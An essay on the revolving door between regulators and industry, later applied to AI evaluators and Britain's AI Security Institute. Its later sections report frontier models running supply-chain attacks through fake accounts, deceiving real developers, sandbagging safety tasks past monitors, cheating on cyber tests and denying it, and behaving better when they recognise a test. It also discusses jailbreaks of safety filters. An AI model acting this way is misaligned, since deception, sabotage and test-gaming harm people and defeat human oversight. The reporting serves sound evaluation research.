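The Boeing engineers who check designs for the FAA stay on Boeing's payroll. Most regulators employ their own staff, but people still move between agencies and industry. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2025), in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, report that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at America's largest listed companies had previously worked in government. More than a third of the 495 had joined their company within two years of leaving government. This movement, known as the revolving door, brings knowledge into an agency, but it may also give officials a reason to go easy on the firms they oversee. Economists have found evidence of both effects, mostly in different jobs.

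### Why an official might go easy

In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the line while arguing against new laws on AI. Stigler reasoned that a few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. In his account, firms gave politicians votes and money in return. Later writers extended the idea to an agency's staff, who might treat a company gently in the hope of a job there.

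If officials trade leniency for jobs, we would expect them to favour the particular firms that might hire them, most of all when those firms are hiring. We would not expect this pattern among colleagues who never leave the agency.

The legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler process he called cultural capture. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, explains that officials may come to see people in the industry as part of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or feel loyal to the ones they know. The deference that David Beim found at the New York Fed fits this description. An official influenced in this way would be lenient towards the whole industry, even if they had no plans to leave the regulator.

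The people regulators deal with can also shape their views. SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to dislike private class actions, and hardly ever with the lawyers who bring them. ProMarket suggests that SEC staff may absorb this dislike. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that research on ordinary enforcement staff has been inconclusive and has missed a different danger, which other scholars summarise as cultural bias among the heads of the SEC's divisions.

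An unbiased official can still depend on the industry for facts. Von Knebel notes that a company can overwhelm a regulator with complicated material or pass on only the evidence that suits it. The resulting mistakes should be worst where the company controls the evidence, as Boeing did with the stronger version of MCAS, and smaller where the regulator gets its own data. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would not reduce these mistakes.

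Staff moves could also make regulation stricter. In 1995 the economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled an official who can build either technical expertise or useful contacts while in government. If firms hire former officials for their expertise, the official has a reason to acquire it and demonstrate it, perhaps by winning hard cases. Officials who later leave for industry should then be tougher than those who stay. Stricter regulation is not always better, however, because officials may also favour needlessly complicated rules if knowing those rules will raise their later pay.

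### Lawyers and bank examiners

The SEC's trial lawyers look more like Che's experts than Stigler's friends of industry. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them left for private law firms. Win rates were not a useful measure because 93 per cent of the cases settled, so the study used how much the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

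In cases involving damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms collected more than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. The results were stronger for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in that specialisation was associated with 28 per cent more in damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. These firms would gain most from SEC leniency, so if lawyers were trading favours for jobs, their cases should have shown weaker enforcement.

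On some measures, though, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firms employed many SEC alumni. This may be because contacts are more valuable in those jobs. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that recruits bring the industry's sympathies with them.

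The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring, and an official can do a favour more quietly by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached court. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly. They reasoned that the SEC could not easily drop a case that had received heavy news coverage, so a lenient lawyer would have to weaken the charges instead, but they found no difference in those cases. That helps a little, though nobody outside the SEC can see the cases it never brought.

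Banking provides a larger but less precise test. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 CVs that current and former bank regulators had posted on a networking site. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector when their agency was imposing its most severe orders on banks. Instead, slightly more left at those times, and many more people joined the regulators. The researchers call their evidence "admittedly naïve", since it shows how many people moved in a given state and year but not how any of them treated a bank.

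*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and the same three economists, makes a sharper comparison. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones. The prospect of future jobs did not explain the leniency, since Lucca and colleagues report that state regulators lost more staff to the private sector when they gave harsher ratings. The state regulators seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources, explanations closer to a shared outlook or a lack of expertise than to bribery.

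We can also partly infer why firms hire regulators from how the firms behave afterwards. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015. A firm's shares beat its industry by an average of 0.6 per cent on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator. Investors might welcome either an expert or a fixer, so this gain fits both theories. But in the following quarter, the part of the firm's share-price volatility that market movements do not explain fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The fall was larger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors banks' risks, and did not occur when the recruit's agency did not regulate the firm.

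A firm that hired former regulators only for favours would have little reason to become safer. Shive and Forster also found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, although they could see only publicly disclosed penalties. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move in and out of industry take more enforcement actions than those who do not. However, the regulators who move also oversee more rules, and more complicated ones, so they may have more to enforce.

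### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these employers are law firms that file patents for inventors. The examiner and the filing firm know who the other is because both names appear on the cover page of the office's letters. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly do so with little scrutiny.

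Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 60 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not pick the easiest applications from firms they favoured.

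There is an innocent explanation. A firm might hire the examiners who already liked its work, as Chicago Booth points out. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- They looked at other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer, where an examiner who wanted to live there might also have hoped for a job. Examiners' grant rates for these firms were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher.
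- They compared years. The favouritism was weaker in recessions, when firms were hiring fewer examiners.
- They looked at where examiners had studied, because people often go back there to work. Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university, and examiners who stayed at the office did not. The choice of university came years before the decisions, so a firm's gratitude cannot account for it.

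The extra patents were also worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common if rough measure of quality. None of this proves that anybody struck a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding, or just a habit of politeness to possible employers, would produce the same pattern and do the same damage.

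Credit-rating analysts, like regulators, judge firms that may later hire them, though they are not public officials. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same company. An improvement in the company's finances should raise all the agencies' ratings and leave the gap between them about the same. Before an analyst left to work for a company, the gap widened in that company's favour, but it did not widen for other companies the analyst rated. The effect was modest; Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

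*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2016) followed 245 analysts between 2000 and 2009 and found that those who moved to investment banks had been more accurate, on average, than others rating similar securities at the same time. But they were no more accurate than others on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. In a later version, Kempf (2017) found that optimistic ratings did not significantly improve an analyst's chance of a job, except at banks whose securities the analyst had recently rated.

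### Why the results differ

Kempf's findings are especially useful because the same analysts behaved differently depending on whom they were judging. They usually built a reputation for accuracy, which banks rewarded, but they lost their advantage in accuracy when they rated a likely employer's securities.

Reputation encourages good work only if other people can recognise it. A highly rated bond that defaults embarrasses the analyst, and a large settlement appears in the SEC lawyer's record. But hardly anybody notices when a patent examiner correctly refuses a weak application, and the damage from a bad patent may emerge only years later, after the examiner has left. Strictness therefore does much less for an examiner's reputation than for an SEC lawyer's.

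It also matters who loses when the official is strict. Aggressive enforcement by the SEC does not hurt the law firms that defend companies against it, and may bring them clients. But a patent examiner who refuses an application directly annoys a possible employer, because the law firm that filed it has to explain the refusal to its client. Commissioners at the Federal Communications Commission were in a similar position, since their votes decided what broadcasters and telephone companies could do. In a 1986 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen found that commissioners who later took industry jobs had shifted their votes towards the industry in their last year.

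Some of the disagreement comes from method. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, which exposes a favour to one of them. A study of average toughness can miss such a favour, because an SEC lawyer who was hard on nine companies but gentle with a tenth in return for a job offer would still look tough on average. deHaan and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such cases. Their results are therefore good evidence that the revolving door does not generally weaken SEC litigation, but weaker evidence that it never leads to a favour.

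### People on loan

A person on secondment already knows that their next employer will be the company that lent them. By the reasoning above, secondments are therefore riskier than ordinary hiring whenever the secondee's work affects that company. But the agency gets someone whose knowledge is current. This matters in a field that changes fast, especially if interactional expertise decays without regular contact, as Collins and Evans suspect.

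According to von Knebel, British departments borrow specialists from private firms, including financial firms, and Singapore sends civil servants into companies and brings company staff into government. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. Under Canada's existing exchange programme, participants stay on their home employer's payroll, and the host organisation usually reimburses the cost.

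American law is unusually specific about employee exchanges between companies and the Defense Department. The company, not the department, pays the employee it sends. The employee counts as a government employee under the main ethics laws, including a criminal ban on working on matters in which they or their employer has a financial interest. They may not see trade secrets or other private information that would be commercially valuable to their company. They may do inherently governmental work, such as making decisions that bind the department, only if the Secretary of Defense asks for it in writing.

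Suppose an agency that tests AI models borrowed an engineer from a developer under rules like these. The engineer could not judge their own company's model because of their financial interest in it. They could not see a rival's unreleased model either, since almost anything about it would be valuable to their employer. They could still help write tests, train the agency's staff and explain how developers usually work. The agency would gain interactional expertise, but it would need other people to examine the models.

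A British case shows why a rule about who decides may not be enough. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported on the four largest accountancy firms, which had lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law. KPMG's secondees had worked on the "patent box", a lower tax rate on profits from patents. The firm then produced a brochure that advertised its part in developing the rules and offered to help clients benefit from them. The firms told the committee that their staff had given technical advice and not decided policy. That may well be true, but KPMG could still profit from what its secondees had learned, or from the impression that it had inside knowledge.

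There is little direct evidence of how secondees behave when they evaluate something. Von Knebel defends secondments partly by citing research that firms often prefer to hire tough regulators. That research is about people who change jobs, whereas a secondee does not need to impress a new employer. Secondments can also leave an agency no more capable than before if the expert leaves and nobody there has learned to do the work.

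### AI evaluators and their next employers

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government evaluator can easily guess who might offer the next job, and will often be testing that company's product. Patent examiners are in a similar position, but an evaluator can prove that they found a serious fault more easily than an examiner can prove that a refusal was well judged. An evaluator who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has the transcript as proof, and AI companies employ people to find such faults.

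Judging from studies of lawyers, examiners and analysts, an AI evaluator is unlikely to hide a fault they have already demonstrated. Leniency is more likely in decisions that nobody can easily check afterwards, such as which dangers to test for, when to stop looking and whether an ambiguous result is acceptable. There have not yet been enough AI evaluators to study in the same way.

Former officials move into the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) is a running list, kept for the campaign group Revolving Door Project, of such moves by people who served under President Biden. The list cannot show whether any of them did the industry a favour while in office, and most government jobs don't involve testing AI models.

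Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looks at a narrower group, 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies. It finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. This is mildly reassuring to anyone who thinks officials take such posts to switch to industry, though the finding would also fit someone who came from industry and returned to it. The group is also weak evidence about evaluators, because a chief AI officer's job is to coordinate their own agency's use of AI, as GovCIO's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* explains. Any favours they did would more likely concern purchases than safety judgements.

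### Four days at the testing centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns had the kind of expertise that governments struggle to hire. According to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Anonymous sources told the Post that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. MeriTalk, summarising the Post's reporting, says that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked.

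Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that while Burns was still going through onboarding, the Commerce Department instead selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department did not say why it had changed its mind, so its account neither confirms nor contradicts the reason given in the Post.

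Burns would have had a real conflict of interest to manage, overseeing tests of models from two recent employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both among the leading developers. An ordinary member of staff can leave such cases to colleagues, but a director who stayed out of everything involving those two companies would have missed much of the centre's most important work.

But the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular, and the reports mention no similar concern about OpenAI. That suggests officials were worried less about conflicts of interest in general than about ties to a company the administration was fighting. Evaluators who think they could be fired for a link to an unpopular company may hesitate to say that its model is safe. Revolving-door rules protect a regulator's independence from the industry, but not from its own government.

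Fall resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over temporarily. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the department about press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall.

### What each remedy costs

Recusal, or staying out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest, is the simplest remedy. American ethics rules generally keep new officials off matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception. A large agency can reassign the work, but a small testing team that hires most of its experts from three or four companies may have nobody who both understands a model and is free to examine it. Hiring from universities and from several rival companies makes recusal easier, because fewer of the experts have to avoid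 the same model.

Divestment, or selling one's shares, removes a direct financial interest in the result. Federal law lets officials postpone the tax on a sale they have to make. Divestment works best for shares that trade on an exchange. A researcher from a private AI company may struggle to find a buyer, or may have to give up shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. Selling also doesn't remove an official's friendships at the company, outlook or hope of going back.

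Cooling-off periods address officials' hope of returning to industry by making them wait before they take certain jobs or contact their old agency. Some bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Senior SEC officials cannot appear before the agency on a client's behalf for a year, but they can still advise behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators joining firms they had regulated, PBS reported in 2014.

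Any such ban makes government jobs less attractive. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88 per cent of the bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. A long ban might keep some of them in their jobs, but it would also stop others from joining. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose evidence of capture is the strongest, decline to recommend a cooling-off period for this reason. They add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

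The cost could be especially high in AI. For example, a researcher who could earn $500,000 a year at a developer but takes a government job at $200,000 would give up $600,000 over two years. A one-year ban on returning to AI companies could cost them up to $500,000 more if they cannot find other work, and their knowledge would be a year out of date by the end. The government could pay their salary during the ban. It could also limit the ban to companies whose models they personally tested, which fits the evidence better than an industry-wide ban. Eckstein and colleagues similarly argue that restrictions should vary with the agency and the job.

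Higher pay would reduce the temptation without shutting anyone out. Axios reported that a federal chief AI officer could earn at most $212,100, while the private-sector median for the same title was about $300,000. The gap is much wider for the best model researchers, and the government is unlikely to close it. But a testing centre needs few people, and paying 100 evaluators an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That is a small sum for a government that may rely on their judgement before a model reaches millions of users.

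*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also calls for higher technical salaries. It proposes a reserve of technologists who would help the government without interrupting their private careers. The reserve could work well for building software, but it would recreate the secondee's problem in model testing, since reservists would still work for the companies whose products the government was judging.

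Agencies can also limit how much any one official can concede to a company. They can assign cases at random, so that staff cannot choose to evaluate companies they hope to join, or alternate between two teams, as state and federal bank examiners do. A second evaluator can repeat the most important tests and look for dangers the first one skipped. The Patent Office assigned cases almost at random and required a supervisor's approval, but examiners still favoured their future employers, so a second evaluator would need enough time to redo the work properly.

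## Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government has tried to hire its own experts on frontier AI from AI companies and universities. In June 2023 it set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants and a minister is accountable for its work. It has no regulatory powers, so it can't license a model, fine a company or order anyone to hand one over for testing.

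### Hiring from the companies it tests

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving had left that post by October. The interim director in May was Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete was director by September.

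Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. If 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The institute could therefore pay its most sought-after researchers more, though it could not match the companies' pay.

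GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* lists obstacles besides money: rigid promotion rules, and security clearances that are hard to get without a long history of living in Britain. A foreign researcher may therefore be unable to attend a classified discussion that needs their expertise. Name-blind recruitment, which many employers use to reduce bias, can also make it harder to spot someone with a rare specialism.

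The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. Staff who used to build models bring contributory expertise, but it dates from their last job. The institute's current contributory expertise is in testing. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. The companies the institute tests are also its staff's most likely next employers, which creates risks.

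### Testing GPT-6 Astra before its release

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The model was apparently Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts during an institute evaluation to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

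The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute then tested whether OpenAI's model would behave similarly. OpenAI gave the institute the model before public release and allowed testers to run it without the cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful activity. With the filters on, the testers could not have told whether the model had behaved well or the filters had stopped it.

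The testers asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation and did not tell it to attack anyone outside the exercise. This time, a program called Petri used other language models to simulate every computer, website and person that Astra dealt with, including those outside the exercise. If Astra wrote to a software developer, for example, a model wrote the reply.

The institute was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. Astra carried them out in 29.2 per cent of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. In Petri's usual design, another model reads and scores each transcript. This lets testers grade far more sessions than people could read, but the scoring model can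 make mistakes.

The institute published a summary and a full paper on 28 September. It found that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This comparison is probably more useful than the 29.2 per cent figure, which depends on the scenarios the testers chose and is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary sessions.

It is harder to tell whether the test changed anything at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company significantly strengthened its protections for the launch, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity. It attributes this to Astra having reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, not to anything the institute found. The changes are consistent with the institute's result, but that doesn't show the result caused them.

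### Faults that developers had missed

In a clearer case from 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it non-public information and versions of the models with some protections removed. That September, the company said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that it had fixed some of the faults by changing its products and retraining its filters. One fault was a product setting that left the system open to a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules.

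This is good evidence, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate faults in its own product. It also resembles the open contests in cryptography. The developer can test whether a jailbreak works even if it couldn't have found the jailbreak itself.

The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release on the institute's first trends report. The release also says that safeguards are improving. The time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

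Reporting how many hours testers spent trying to jailbreak a model is more informative than reporting a pass or a fail. A tester who gives up after a day can report only that a day was not enough, which readers can compare with how long a terrorist group or a hostile state might keep trying. Several hours is still a short time, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

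### A network called Zero Energy

Unlike the supply-chain test, which measured what a model chooses to do, most of the institute's cyber work measures what a model can do, often on a "range", a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

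The institute built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with up-to-date security practices and automatic controls, according to *英国监管机构测试* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a *Financial Times* report. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

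The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke in on every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The model's 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of what it can do on this network. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time, so the true rate is probably higher. But no human security team was watching the range, so the result does not show that the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage once inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up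 also gave the model a head start. The runs therefore do not show that it could do the part of the job the mistake let it skip, only that it could do the rest.

The National Cyber Security Centre combined results from the institute's range with its own knowledge of the defences it regularly sees in British companies. It judged that the newest models could possibly, and even probably, break into some of these companies' networks without human help, a conclusion the test alone could not support.

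Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that progress still surprised the institute. The institute spent longer building its Zero Energy range than OpenAI took to go from a model that always failed it to one that always succeeded. Once a model beats a range every time, the range can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

### What a failure leaves open

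A genuine success proves that a model has an ability, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model had failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, its true success rate could still be 22 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate and $50 an attempt, an attacker would expect to pay about $230 for each successful break-in.

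That allows only for bad luck, but the testers may also have failed to get the model's best performance, perhaps because they gave it clumsy instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A criminal who works on the problem for six months may find what a testing team missed in two weeks. So the institute's failure to get GPT-5.6 Sol to break into Zero Energy doesn't show that nobody else could.

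The institute tries to narrow this gap by removing safeguards and giving models the kinds of tools an attacker would have. It is also fairly open about the gap that remains. 凤凰网 quotes it as saying that new behaviour in the two Astra models led it to believe that their real ability may exceed what it has reported.

The model itself may also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI found that the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, including attempts to find faults in AI systems, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

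In 2025 the institute published an experiment on whether testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models, some of which held back on certain tasks, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because a model that holds back can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Examining the models' internal workings seemed more promising at first but also proved unreliable.

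Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models that had been holding back performed at full strength. Some of the honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A government may care more about what a model can do than about whether it was hiding the ability. But this method requires permission to retrain the model, which is much greater access than permission to ask it questions.

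In July the institute tested whether five frontier models would cheat at cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most did not admit it when questioned. A model that gets the right answer by an improper route has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the test was meant to measure. Even when a model succeeds, then, somebody has to examine how it reached the answer, and the institute cannot simply rely on the model's own account.

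### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* found that models can often tell tests from real use when asked. They sometimes also say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of sessions in one automated audit. The model may have suspected a test more often than that, since it could do so without mentioning it.

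This matters most when a new model looks safer than an old one. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in tests that followed up the August incident, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are improved training and a greater ability to recognize the test.

Those explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of the sessions it does not identify as tests, and in none that it does. If it identifies 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 6 per cent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but identifies 95 per cent, they will see it in 1.5 per cent. The measured rate will have fallen by three-quarters even though the successor is no safer.

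Recognising a simulation could also push the rate up, because a model that realises nobody is real might attack more freely, as a person might in a video game. This could explain some of Astra's 29.2 per cent, while other simulations may have shown no attacks because Astra suspected a test and held back. Without knowing what Astra believed in each session, nobody can say which effect was larger.

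The institute's main response is to make its tests more realistic and then check that realism. To evaluate whether four models would sabotage safety research, it built a setting that imitated how an AI company uses a coding assistant internally. It then showed the models transcripts from this setting and from real use, and they could not reliably tell the two apart. This check makes a finding of no sabotage more credible, but only for that setting and those models, so the institute has to repeat it for each new model.

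The real internet is the most realistic setting for tests, but it is risky, as the institute learned in August, because the agents could reach real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, restricted internet access and started to monitor tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its work around the end of September. A fully simulated world removes the danger, but its invented websites and people may reveal to the agents that they are being tested.

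### The White House's request

The institute needed the companies' consent for all of this, and in September 2026 that consent turned out to depend on the US government too. Around 9 September, news sites reported that the institute had not received Anthropic's new model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit it.

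On 24 September Politico gave a different explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

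OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. The official's reason had some merit, since a model that is very good at finding security holes might find some in American government systems, and it makes sense to fix those before more people have the model. But the institute wanted to test the model, not to deploy it, and Britain also has systems to secure.

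On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the change. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions about the reversal.

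Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* stories. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already held back for at least two weeks when Politico published. The institute's December results suggest that cooperation had recovered with at least OpenAI, because the institute could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards unless the company had helped.

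Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. A company may find it hard to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways, as with the satellite operators that withheld pictures of Iran. Outsiders had spent two weeks blaming Anthropic for a decision that may not have been entirely its own.

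### Would legal powers help?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting top specialists on lower pay. Ten other countries now have similar bodies, often with British help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and want it to do more work that does not depend on that access, such as helping private testing firms become trustworthy and researching how to verify what AI agents do.

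Critics doubt that a body without powers is enough. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute needs the goodwill of AI companies. Examiners at the New York Fed similarly thought they needed bankers' goodwill, and they went easy on banks to keep it.

The institute's published work shows little sign of that. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked people without permission more often than its predecessors did, even though the institute needed OpenAI's agreement to test the next model. It also disclosed its own failure in August. But The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether it has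 ever softened or dropped a finding to keep a company's cooperation.

Parliament also has trouble getting the evidence. In November the Commons business committee asked Anthropic about parts the company had removed from an outside evaluator's report on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify" the evaluator's work.

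A law could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, and to provide versions without safeguards. It would probably work well against a company that was only reluctant to share its models. It would be less effective if the American government forbade the company to share a model, since the company would then have to break American law or delay its British launch. It also would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to American organisations. Companies that now volunteer information might give only what the law required.

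The government has not chosen this route so far. In October Narayan was preparing to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches. The changes apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, not to the testing of models. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common international standards.

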